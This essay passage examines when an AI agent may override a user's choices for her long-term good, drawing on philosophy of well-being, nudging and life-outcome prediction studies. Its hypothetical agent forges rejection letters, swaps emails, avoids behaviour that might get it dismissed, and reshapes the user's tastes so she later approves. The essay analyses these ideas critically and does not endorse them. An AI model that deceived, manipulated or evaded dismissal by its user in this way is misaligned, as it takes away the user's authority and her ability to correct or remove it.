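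Sparrow considers a guarantee of this kind and admits that it stretches republican ideas to their limits. He answers that the machine could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would live at its mercy. Their freedom would be safe only if the machine could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent at all. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. Believers likewise say that God cannot want anything evil, and they still regard God as an agent.

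Whether a perfectly reliable guardian dominates Ines then depends on how one reads Pettit. In the definition that Sparrow quotes, power over her is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track her interests as she judges them. An unchangeable good nature might count as forcing the agent to track her interests, but they must still be her interests as she judges them. In later work, which Luck quotes, Pettit calls interference arbitrary when the person subjected to it does not control it, and he says that paternalists dominate people because they act on their own interpretation of what is good for those people. On this reading, the agent's goodness does not affect whether it dominates Ines. It could avoid dominating her by binding itself to her judgment, but then it could not keep her from the city once she had heard the warning and decided to go.

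Luck accepts that even a perfectly good guardian would dominate people, but questions whether that would be so bad. Sparrow's argument applies equally to God, who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone convinced by it should therefore also hope that God does not exist, which might surprise many of Pettit's admirers. Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* rather than maximal freedom, meaning the most they can have while a suitable guardian can still interfere when that would be right. In Luck's example, a decadent future humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that cannot act against human interests lets this happen, and everyone else in the galaxy is killed or conquered. An AI that can act against human interests intervenes, and Luck thinks most people would prefer this second AI.

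They probably would, but the example concerns harm to others, which even Mill would allow a guardian to prevent, so it does not support overriding Ines for her own good. Luck comes closer with a point from Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck grants that this depends on how vulnerable children are. Using the point against Ines would require arguing that adults are like children compared with God or a superintelligence, which Luck does not do.

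A more promising reply is to let Ines dismiss the agent whenever she likes. Its power over her would then depend on her will, much as a government's power depends on its citizens. This would meet Sparrow's demand for an ultimate check, as long as the agent could not refuse to go. A promise to leave would not be enough, because the agent could still choose whether to keep it.

She would also have to know about the agent and its decisions, since otherwise she could not dismiss it or contest them. No covert option could pass this test, not even the swapped emails. She would also have to remain able to dismiss the agent after long use. A person can take the earring off on the first day, but by the time it is directing her muscles, she has little of her mind left to make that decision. Ines's agent could have a similar effect without damaging her brain, because it would know long before she did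 which remarks or mistakes might lead her to send it away, and it could avoid them all.

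## Who settles what counts as harm over a whole life?

An agent that Ines tried to dismiss might reply that it was only protecting her from harm. Ten years of addiction are bad, but if the agent keeps her out of the city, it replaces one whole life with another that lacks the friend and the work. On the usual philosophical account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. A painful operation that saves her leg hurts for weeks but does her no harm overall. Likewise, moving to the city harms Ines only if her life as a whole is worse than it would have been at home.

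The simplest way to compare two lives is to score each year and add up the scores. Say Ines has sixty years left. In the city, she has ten years at −5 and fifty at 8, which makes 350. At home, she has sixty years at 6, which makes 360, so the move harms her slightly. If the good years in the city score 9, the city total rises to 400 and the move benefits her, even with the addiction. An agent could foresee every event in both lives and still get this wrong, because it also has to know how good each year is for her and whether adding up years is the right method.

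### Is a life worth the sum of its years?

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that how good a life is does not depend only on the total well-being in it. He describes two lives that contain equal amounts of well-being. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and rises to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins blissfully and declines through a disastrous middle age into a miserable old age. He thinks most people would call the first life better. Adding up years would also mean that an unhappy childhood permanently lowered the best total a person could reach, yet nobody finishes the opening chapters of a biography thinking that its subject is already "fifteen years in the hole".

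The philosopher Michael Slote had explained such preferences by giving later years more weight. Velleman doesn't think timing explains them. A politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else, probably wouldn't mind which. He would mind a great deal if he learned that the earlier success would come just before a collapse and the later one would end a long climb. He would also see a difference between escaping his years of struggle by winning an election and escaping them by winning the lottery, even if both left him equally well off from then on, because the election would make the struggle worthwhile and the lottery would make it pointless.

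Velleman's explanation is that later events change what earlier ones mean. According to the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), a later event does this if it changes which judgments of the earlier event are true and which emotions about it are appropriate. Velleman's clearest example is a person whose marriage is unhappy for ten years. In one life, the couple work through their troubles and become happy together. In another, they divorce, and the person is just as happy with somebody else. The ten years were equally bad in both lives, but in the first they became the foundation of the couple's later happiness, while in the second they were wasted.

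Ines might recover from her addiction in a clinic, start helping out there, and find that she wants to do this work. Or she might have found the same work through a colleague in her first month, so that the addiction only delayed it. On Velleman's view, the first life could be better than the second even if every year in one scored the same as the corresponding year in the other. The agent would therefore have to foresee how the events in each life relate to one another, which it couldn't work out from the yearly scores alone.

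The agent's interference would also become part of the story. If it forges a rejection and Ines then does well at home, she may look back on her success as a comeback from a rejection that never happened.

Velleman holds that later events can change the meaning of a bad year but can't make it any less bad at the time. He thinks people have two sets of interests, one in how they are doing at each moment and one in how their lives go as a whole, and that neither automatically overrides the other. So Ines has a complaint at 27, in the middle of the addiction, that her happiness at 60 does not remove. On this view the agent also lacks a common unit for comparing the two kinds of interest, since no amount of momentary well-being need make up for a bad turn in the life story, or the reverse.

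Kraut, in a later chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, rejects this. He thinks we judge a life by adding up the good and subtracting the bad, and that the shape of the story matters only when it affects the person's experience. Someone who saved her marriage will usually feel differently about the bad years than someone who gave up on hers, so Kraut can explain much of how people react to Velleman's examples. Velleman stipulates that the two people are equally well off at every moment, but readers may find that hard to keep in mind when comparing them.

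The two philosophers disagree most clearly about facts the person never learns. Kraut thinks a false comeback is just as good as a real one if it feels the same. An agent that deceives Ines for her own good is relying on this view, which many people would find hard to accept about their own lives.

Others look for positions in between. *A new well-being atomism* defends the view that the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments, but holds that a good account of momentary well-being can make room for relationships between moments and for narrative. In *The View from everywhere*, Schechtman (2022) agrees with Velleman that people see their lives from more than one perspective, but she counts more than two and denies that they have separate interests. If she is right, the agent does not have to weigh the 27-year-old's complaint as a separate claim against the interests of the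 whole life. All these philosophers could accept the same forecast of Ines's two lives and still rank those lives differently.

### Advice from a fully informed self

Perhaps Ines should rank them, once she knows everything relevant. In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who understood his condition would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

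The adviser has to say what she wants for the actual person, because her own needs are different. A version of Ines who already spoke perfect Japanese would not want lessons herself, but she might want Ines to have them.

This standard would suit a benevolent agent. It makes an informed version of Ines the final judge, so the agent could claim to be carrying out her judgment instead of substituting its own. If the agent knew her well enough, it could also work out what that version of her would say.

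But Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each is like for the person living it, which she can learn only by experiencing both, not from a written report. Some lives, though, are the way they are partly because the person has never experienced anything else. Sobel mentions an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. An adviser who has already lived as a banker and a rock musician can't experience that life as the Amish person does. Similarly, an adviser who remembers the addiction and the friend can't experience the life of the Ines who stayed at home and never knew of either.

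The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and regain all her memories at the end. She would then remember what mattered to her in each life, but to choose, she would still need to care about some things more than others, and it is unclear which life those priorities should come from.

Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. How well someone can appreciate a life depends on her character. A restless person and a contented one will see different things in forty years spent in the same town, and nobody can be fully restless and fully contented at once. So there may be no single point of view from which a person could appreciate every life open to her. If we changed the adviser's character until she could appreciate more of them, she would become less like Ines, and Ines would have less reason to listen to her. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts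 of the Good* describes the intuition behind this worry, which is that the ends by which we judge the success of a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

Another difficulty, which Velleman raised in 1988, is that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she pictures them, so "full information" may not lead to a single answer. The agent that knows a hundred honest ways to describe the city would face this problem.

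None of this affects Lonnie, because he will be the same sort of person, with the same wish to feel better, whether he drinks milk or water. The informed adviser is a useful standard for choices like his, and would be for Ines too if addiction were all she would find in the city. It fails when each option would lead her to judge her life by different values.

Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, concludes that a person's preferences between two lives should not settle which is better for her. If Ines would prefer the city when living there and home when living at home, those preferences would make each life both better and worse than the other. He thinks a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while she is leading it, not by how she would have felt about it from another life. We could then compare how Ines would feel about the city while living there with how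 she would feel about home while living there, without anyone having to appreciate both at once. But this favours lives that make people easy to please, a drawback that becomes serious if the agent can change what pleases them.

### Will she be glad afterwards?

Thaler and Sunstein let the people nudged judge whether a nudge was good for them. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, which L. A. Paul and Sunstein restated in 2019, a nudge is legitimate if people who have been nudged "deem themselves to be better off" afterwards. This judgment is hypothetical because, as Pettigrew explains, the nudger has to work out what the person would say if she had all the evidence, unlimited time to think, and no biases or errors of reasoning.

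Someone still has to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew's example is a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and would be nudged to pay £200. If she prefers to keep the £60 because she cares little about herself in old age, whether she is making an error depends on whether caring so little is irrational. Economists and philosophers disagree about that, and Pettigrew thinks the nudger should nearly always go by the worker's own idea of rationality. He also notes that the question has to be whether she is glad that somebody nudged her, not just whether she is glad of the choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

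Paul and Sunstein object that a nudge can change the person who judges it. Suppose the government had nudged the man in Pettigrew's adoption example, who used to prefer a child-free life, toward adopting. He is now glad of the nudge, so it is acceptable by his own judgment, even though it served an end he did not have when the government acted. In a blog post, Pettigrew adds that even a long campaign of subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might be acceptable by this test if the parent thought the child was worth it.

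*Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) finds the same fault in milder policies. Some researchers suggest that cafeterias use smaller plates to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food, and report that customers are just as satisfied. But people also judge a proper helping by the size of the plate. The smaller plates may simply have given them a new standard, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they were making a mistake before.

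An agent that kept Ines at home could do well on this test. By 40 she may have a partner, children and a job she likes. In the imaginary interview she would learn about the friend and the work she missed, but she would have no attachment to either. She might still object to a forged letter, since the question covers the method as well as the result. She would be less likely to object if the agent shaped her tastes instead, because it could also shape how she felt about that.

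Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why later gladness is a poor guide in these cases. Harman's main point is that even perfectly reasonable gladness can be bad evidence about what someone should do. Later gladness is often good evidence, as when someone deciding between finishing a paper and seeing a film realises that tomorrow she will be glad she worked. It is bad evidence if her gladness will be unreasonable, as when a drug makes her delighted with terrible decisions.

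Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is wondering whether to have a baby. If she does, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Harman thinks this later preference will be entirely reasonable, even though waiting would have been much better for the girl. But it will be reasonable because she loves a particular child, so it gives her no reason to conceive at fourteen, when there is no child to love.

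The mistake comes from treating desires like beliefs. If someone knows she will later hold a belief for good reasons and be at least as well informed, she arguably ought to hold it now, because the truth will not have changed. But what people can reasonably want changes as they come to love different people and as their characters change. Harman therefore lists cases in which "I'll be glad I did it" is not a good reason, including when the gladness comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

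Both apply to Ines, wherever she lives. In the city she will be glad she came because of the friend, and at home she will be glad she stayed because of the people she met there. The agent cannot break the tie by asking which Ines would be *more* glad. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but once it was born, Mary would not be able to bear the thought of it not existing. If she has no fifth child, she will be glad of that too, but only mildly, because people feel less strongly about a prudent choice than about someone they love.

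In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) examines the same reasoning when one person decides for another. She retells a story about an old French clown who said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The son's gratitude does not begin to justify what the father did. Howard thinks the father's mistake was to consider only one future. If he had left the boy's legs alone, his son would have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had to wonder whether the son was just making the best of having fewer options.

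Howard proposes comparing the person's attitudes in every relevant future. The case for an intervention is strongest when the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted its absence. This gives clear answers in some versions of Ines's case. If the city offered only addiction, she would regret going and be glad that someone had stopped her. If it also offered the friend and the work, she might be glad either way, and Howard says the decision then has to rest on other grounds.

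Howard and Harman also disagree about a real decision, whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. Harman believes parents should choose the implant because deafness closes off more than it makes available. Howard doubts that anyone has shown this, and notes that many members of the Deaf community would reject the comparison. Both accept that the grown child would probably be glad of whichever decision the parents made. So people can agree about how a person will feel and still disagree about whether there was a harm to prevent.

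### Pettigrew's repair

Asking the person both before and after the nudge improves the test. It rules out nudging the man who preferred to be child-free, because he would have refused beforehand. But Pettigrew shows that asking twice is still not enough. He compares two cases, Happy Parent and Unhappy Parent, and gives numbers for how much the person values each life at each time.

| Case and time | Value of the child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
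|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before the choice | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Happy Parent, after not adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Unhappy Parent, before the choice | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent, after not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Unhappy Parent slightly prefers parenthood both before adopting, by 128 to 120, and afterwards, by 12 to 8. So this person would approve of a nudge towards adoption at both times. Yet after adopting, they will value their life at only 12. Without a child, they would have kept a life they valued at 120, with slight regret. Asking only which life someone prefers at each time doesn't show that adopting makes them value both lives less.

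Pettigrew calls the numbers in the table *local utilities*, because each records how much a person values a whole life at one time. He argues that someone making a decision acts on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, rather as a government acts for citizens who disagree. They should therefore use their *global utility*, a weighted average of those selves' local utilities. With one present self and one future self, the formula for each option is:

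global utility = (weight of present self × its local utility) + (weight of future self × its local utility)

Pettigrew supposes the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4. For Happy Parent, adopting then comes to (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 6 + 32 = 38. The child-free life comes to 12, because both selves in that life value it at 12. For Unhappy Parent, adopting comes to (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 96 + 3 = 99, against 120 for the child-free life.

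Under his revised test, a nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. The second check matters because people tend to give most weight to their present self. If the weights swap after the adoption, Happy Parent's figure for parenthood rises from 38 to 98, and Unhappy Parent's falls from 99 to 41. So the test permits nudging Happy Parent but not Unhappy Parent.

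The verdict on Unhappy Parent seems right, but the one on Happy Parent is harder to accept. Happy Parent was the case that caused trouble for the original test, and Pettigrew first says that the nudge does not seem legitimate. The revised test permits it anyway. At the time of the nudge, the person still prefers a child-free life by 12 to 8, and counts as agreeing only because the calculation includes a future parent who may never exist. With these numbers, adopting comes out ahead if that future self gets more than 1/30 of the total weight.

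Pettigrew's account avoids some of the earlier problems. It needs no adviser who can appreciate every life, since each self reports only the values it holds at its own time. It can also accommodate some of Velleman's view, because each self values the whole life and may care about its shape. But it assumes that different selves' numbers are on one scale, so that an 8 before adopting means the same as an 8 afterwards. Anyone who doubts that a single adviser could compare the two lives may also doubt that anyone could put both selves' values on one scale.

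Here is how the calculation might go for Ines, with invented numbers and a third self for the years of addiction:

| Self | Value of the city life | Value of the home life |
|---|---|---|
| Ines at 22, fully informed | 60 | 50 |
| Ines at 27 | 5 | 60 |
| Ines at 50 | 100 | 60 |

If all three selves get equal weight, the city averages 55 and home about 57, so keeping her at home looks better. If Ines at 22 gives herself half the weight and each later self a quarter, the city averages about 56 and home 55. Because the answer changes with the weights, the agent can know all six numbers and still not know whether keeping her at home would prevent a harm.

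### Weights that are unknown or unset

Pettigrew thinks people ought to give each of their selves some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. They may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will affect especially badly. The 27-year-old Ines surely qualifies for this extra weight. Beyond that, he thinks a person is free to favour her present self, favour the future selves she feels closest to, or treat all her selves alike.

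A nudger therefore has to find out which weights the person uses. Pettigrew suggests looking at what she says, what she has chosen before, and what other people like her say and choose. If most people give little weight to selves they can't identify with, and someone says she can't recognise herself in the parent she would become, she is probably giving that parent little weight. This is harder than finding out that people want to be healthy, but he notes that governments already need such information to justify even an ordinary nudge, such as the one towards higher pension payments.

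Many people have never set any weights. At 22, Ines has probably not considered how much her 50-year-old self should count. Pettigrew distinguishes two kinds of means paternalist in such cases. One would nudge her only if she would choose weights that favoured the nudge if she thought about it. The other would nudge her whatever she would have decided, as long as she had not decided yet. He accepts the first position, given strong evidence, and rejects the second.

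He rejects the second because of who would be shaping her values, not because it violates her autonomy. She may well endorse her new values afterwards, and nobody chooses all their values from nothing. But a government that nudged people into new ends would overreach, much as it would if it put party propaganda in schools, and he extends the point to any actor with very significant power over a person's life.

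That description fits the agent, but it is less clear that his objection applies. He accepts that some people will object to this power on principle, and others because those who have it are likely to misuse it. If the agent's goodwill is certain, only the objection on principle remains.

The agent could take the route Pettigrew permits and predict how Ines would set her weights. It would be much better at this than any government. But her answer might depend on the timing and wording of the question. If she would favour the woman of 50 after a good conversation with her grandmother and the woman of 22 after a good party, there may be no fact about what she would decide. The agent would then be setting her weights for her by choosing which conversation to imagine.

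### A future self made to order

Under Pettigrew's calculation, a powerful agent could also get almost any life approved by making the person's future self more satisfied. In Happy Parent, 32 of the 38 points come from the satisfied future self.

Suppose Ines now values a new life at 0, and values the alternative at 50 both now and later. If her future self has a weight of 1/4, the agent needs her to later value the new life at more than 200. If she distrusts that future self and cuts its weight to 1/20, the threshold rises to 1,000. As long as satisfaction has no upper limit, no positive weight is small enough to stop the agent. The second check doesn't stop it either, because a future Ines who is delighted with the new life will give that plenty of weight.

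An upper limit on how much anyone can value a life would help. With a limit of 100 and a weight of 1/4, the life that Ines rejects could never score above 25. But somebody would have to justify the limit, and a determined agent could still get its way in the closer cases. Pettigrew's exception for abhorrent values does not apply, because there is nothing abhorrent about a woman being blissfully happy in her home town.

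The political philosopher John Rawls considered a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up a belief and then approve of the treatment. He thought her approval did nothing to justify it. Howard thinks we shouldn't exclude all approval that an intervention produces, because all values have causes. Parents who insist on piano lessons, for example, are partly responsible for the love of music that later makes their child grateful. In her view, such approval counts if the person can defend the new value on grounds other than how she came by it. This test would exclude approval that somebody had simply implanted, but not approval that a skilful agent had produced by spending years giving Ines excellent reasons to love her home town.

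Fabian and Dold would instead rely on "agentic" preferences, which people form by trying things and noticing how they feel. Their example is someone who wants to be an astronaut, keeps finding excuses to miss gymnastics, and loves a course in astrochemistry. If missing the training makes her miserable, she may need to try another sport; if it doesn't, she may be better suited to research on the ground. The preferences that survive this process are fairly stable and more her own than a sudden craving would be.

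By this standard, Ines at 22 does not yet know what she wants, and taking the job is one way she could find out. An agent would deprive her of that evidence by keeping her at home, or distort it by shaping her tastes. The approach works better for choosing food in a cafeteria than for addiction, because addiction also changes what people find rewarding, and because some experiments take ten years of a person's life.

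### Who has standing to decide?

AI developers have begun to face a version of this problem. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid doing harm. They ask when a system might resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her long-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. Their candidates are individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions, or some combination of these.

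They leave the question open but lean towards individuals and communities keeping the power to choose what a system aims at. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They also warn against measuring well-being by a single quantity such as happiness or productivity, since a flourishing life may include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering.

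The candidates could easily disagree about Ines. A community that values closeness to family might see her leaving as a loss even without the addiction, while one that values vocation might think the work worth ten bad years. A company would probably need a general rule that applied to millions of people who weigh such things differently. Giving the decision to Ines avoids both problems, but it doesn't settle which version of her should make it. At 27 she would very likely choose to stay at home, and at 50 she might choose to go. Only the 22-year-old exists yet, so only she can say how much her older selves' choices should count.

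## How well can harm in a person's life be foreseen?

So far the agent has known in advance what would happen to Ines. No real parent, state or machine has that knowledge, but researchers have begun to measure how close anyone can get to it. They take detailed records of many people up to a certain date, predict what happened next, and compare the predictions with what did happen. The studies below predict outcomes such as poor grades, eviction, the birth of a child, illness and early death, but none of them covers an addiction like Ines's.

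### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a fifteen-year-old: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family faced eviction, the main carer lost a job, or the main carer took part in job training. The teams had 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and ninth birthday, and the real outcomes for half the families to train their models on.

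The organisers scored the predictions with a number called R², which compares a model's errors with the errors of someone who gives the average as the answer for every family:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and no more than 0.06 for any other outcome (Salganik and Edin, 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*). Because R² is based on squared errors, even these scores make the models look slightly better than they are. With an R² of 0.19, a model's typical error is still 90 per cent as large as the error from guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9.

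A simple model used only four facts chosen by an expert: the mother's education, marital status, and race or ethnicity at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. It did nearly as well as the winning entries and better than many of the others. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, job loss and job training, the predictions were good for families who didn't experience the event and poor for families who did, which is a problem for an agent trying to foresee harm.

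### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, so that they would not look for an explanation that fitted.

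Bella had a happy childhood, and the model predicted an average grade of 3.06 out of 4, but she got 1.50. After the last data collection, when she was nine, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella was left more or less without a parent. Charles got 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and during the one term that counted he attended from the basement, where he played video games. His mother then banned him from the basement, and he went back to getting As.

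Other facts could have been found before age nine, but the survey did not record them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school and later a home. The model predicted an average of 3.04 for Lola, and she got 3.75. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the worst answer available. That put her in the same group as children with a rather cool relationship, although her mother ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out. The model predicted 2.71 for Hennessey, and she got 1.25.

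Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Suppose two pupils have identical records, but one later has a grade average of 2.0 and the other 4.0. A model must predict the same average for both. Its best prediction is 3.0, which is off by one point for each pupil, so the average squared error is 1. The researchers call this *irreducible error* because no method can lower it using the same records. If the model predicts 3.5 instead, the squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. The extra 0.25 is *learning error*, which a better method or more examples could remove.

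"Irreducible" is slightly misleading here, because it means irreducible *given those records*. A survey question about neighbours might have distinguished Lola from children whose records looked just like hers. Her irreducible error came from that gap in the survey, whereas Bella's came from an event that happened after the survey stopped.

Adding more facts reduces irreducible error, but it can also increase learning error unless the number of people grows as well. Even if all 12,942 facts had been yes-or-no answers, there would have been 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost no two people in the data are therefore alike, so a model's predictions depend on guesses about which differences matter. The interviews did not turn up a few missing questions that would have fixed the predictions, because each child seemed to need a different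 one. In Ananthaswamy's *The Book of Life*, an account of later work at Princeton, Salganik says that nobody can yet measure which of the two kinds of error is larger.

### Predicting 484 outcomes

Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same survey in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026). They again used data up to age nine to predict what the survey found at fifteen, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The outcomes ranged from breakfast habits and honours classes to school suspensions and selling drugs.

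The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the procedure did no better than guessing the average for everyone. A few outcomes were much easier:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Main carer is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
| Darkness of the child's skin | 0.58 |
| Child's weight | 0.56 |
| Household income | 0.53 |

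Most of these change slowly, and anyone who knew the family when the child was nine could have made a fair guess at them. Even here, the elaborate models added little. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with one that used only one fact, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. The gain for height was about 0.3, but a model that used two facts, the child's sex and height at nine, did about as well as the winning model.

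A weaker pattern was that facts about parents were easier to predict than facts about the teenagers, with medians of 0.11 and 0.02. Another was that broad measures combining several questions were easier to predict than single ones, presumably because chance effects tend to cancel out. If this second pattern holds more widely, an agent could more easily foresee that Ines will have a hard time in her twenties than that she will become addicted in one city and recover after ten years. It would be harder still to foresee that she will meet one particular friend. The agent's forecasts might then include the general danger but leave out the particular goods that came with it, which would make intervening look better than it is.

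A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 5 per cent of families face eviction, and a model can identify a group, making up a tenth of all families, whose risk is 20 per cent. Its R² would be only about 0.05. A city could do some good by offering those families advice about rent, because they are four times as likely as the average family to need it. But four out of five of them would not have faced eviction, so the model's forecast would be a terrible reason to move any of them out of their home.

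Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, and they say that newer ones might do better. The survey also covered only a few thousand children, and the models predicted six years ahead. But the models had an advantage because they were trained on data from children of the same age, in the same years, as the children they were tested on. A real forecaster has to learn from an older generation, and the world may have changed since then.

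### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used national government registers covering nearly six million people, with details of their jobs, homes, incomes and relatives going back to the 1990s. Others used a survey that asked about health, values, relationships and plans, but outcomes were known for only 1,382 people in it.

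Since most people did not have a child in those three years, a model could be right most of the time by always predicting no birth. Sivak and colleagues therefore used a score called F1, which combines two fractions. *Recall* is the share of actual births that the model predicts, and *precision* is the share of its predicted births that actually happen:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

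The best model scored 0.59 on the registers and 0.76 on the survey. Part of the difference arose because births were more common among the survey's respondents, but the survey score was still 0.63 after two adjustments for this. So about a thousand people's answers to a few well-chosen questions predicted births at least as well as decades of official records on millions.

The most valuable question was whether and when people intended to have a child. A model given only the answer to that question scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the survey entries beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed the question from two of the strongest models, the models' scores fell substantially, and nothing else in the survey made up for it. An agent can therefore learn a great deal about events that people choose by asking them what they intend. An agent that hides its existence from Ines gives up the easiest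 way to find out what she is likely to do. Intentions are less help in predicting an addiction, because hardly anyone plans to become addicted.

Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much better anyone could have done. They created artificial people whose chances of having a child depended only on their age, whether they had a partner, and whether they wanted a child. Everyone stuck to their intentions. Then they added luck in how long couples took to conceive, whether pregnancies miscarried, and whether contraception failed. A model that knew all three facts about everyone still made mistakes, which could come only from luck. Its F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for a population like the survey's and between 0.88 and 0.96 for one like the registers', depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

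The real models fell well short of this ceiling, so biological luck explains only part of their errors. But the simulation probably makes life look too predictable. Its people never change their minds, lose a partner or put off trying for a child because of a new job, all of which depend partly on chance.

### A thousand people and 77 false alarms

The register model correctly identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child and 91 per cent of those who did not. To apply this to a harm, suppose that an agent acts on forecasts of addiction with the same error rates for 1,000 people, 150 of whom would become addicted.

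The agent finds 64 per cent of the 150, or 96 people, and misses the other 54. It also wrongly flags 9 per cent of the 850 who would have been fine, or about 77 people. It therefore flags about 173 people in total. If Ines is one of them, the chance that she is heading for addiction is 96 in 173, or about 55 per cent.

The next table adds two variations. One uses the rates of the survey model, which found 66 per cent of births and correctly cleared 98 per cent of other people. The other applies the register model's rates to a much rarer harm.

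| Out of 1,000 people | Register rates, 150 face the harm | Survey rates, 150 face the harm | Register rates, 20 face the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 96 | 99 | 13 |
| Missed | 54 | 51 | 7 |
| False alarms | 77 | 17 | 88 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 55% | 85% | 13% |

With the survey's rates, the agent finds about as many people and raises far fewer false alarms. When a harm is rare, most of the agent's alarms are false, even at the same error rates, because the people who are not in danger far outnumber those who are. Many of the harms one would most like to prevent are rare. The agent could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more people in danger.

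How much a false alarm hurts someone depends on what the agent does next. If it warns all 173 people, 77 of them have an uncomfortable conversation and perhaps worry for a while. If it forges 173 rejections, 77 people lose a job that would have done them no harm. Nobody would discover these mistakes, because all 77 would stay at home and avoid addiction, as the agent intended, and so would look like successes.

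### More hopeful results

Other researchers are more optimistic. The best-known model, life2vec, represents a life as a text in which each hospital visit, change of job or move to another town is a sentence. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained it on Danish registers and used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would survive the next four years. They conclude that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

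Their model scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and beat the alternatives by 11 per cent. That is an improvement, but "accurate" overstates it. The register-based predictions of Dutch births would score about 0.52 on the ordinary version of the same scale, and Sivak and colleagues call those predictions only moderately accurate. The tasks are different, so this does not show that births are easier to predict than deaths. One team in the Dutch competition adapted life2vec to predict births, and it scored 0.57, slightly below the winning model, which was more conventional.

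Language models offer another approach, because they already contain some information about how lives usually go before they are trained on any life records. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given a person's life up to some point, the model predicted the type of the next recorded event correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, and both the type and the person's age correctly 35.3 per cent of the time. The best conventional method scored 58.2 and 15.0 per cent. Most of the gain was therefore in predicting timing, which would matter to an agent deciding when to step in.

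But many of these events are easy to guess. After somebody starts military service, the next event is nearly always finishing it. The model was much less accurate for death, which it correctly predicted as the next event in 29.8 per cent of cases, though that was nearly three times the figure for the best alternative. All the models were least accurate for people in their twenties, like Ines, when many events happen in a short time. The 20 types of event also left out moving house. The model produces a single future for each person, without any reliable indication of how likely it is. Liu and colleagues say that this last problem needs solving before anyone applies the model to individuals.

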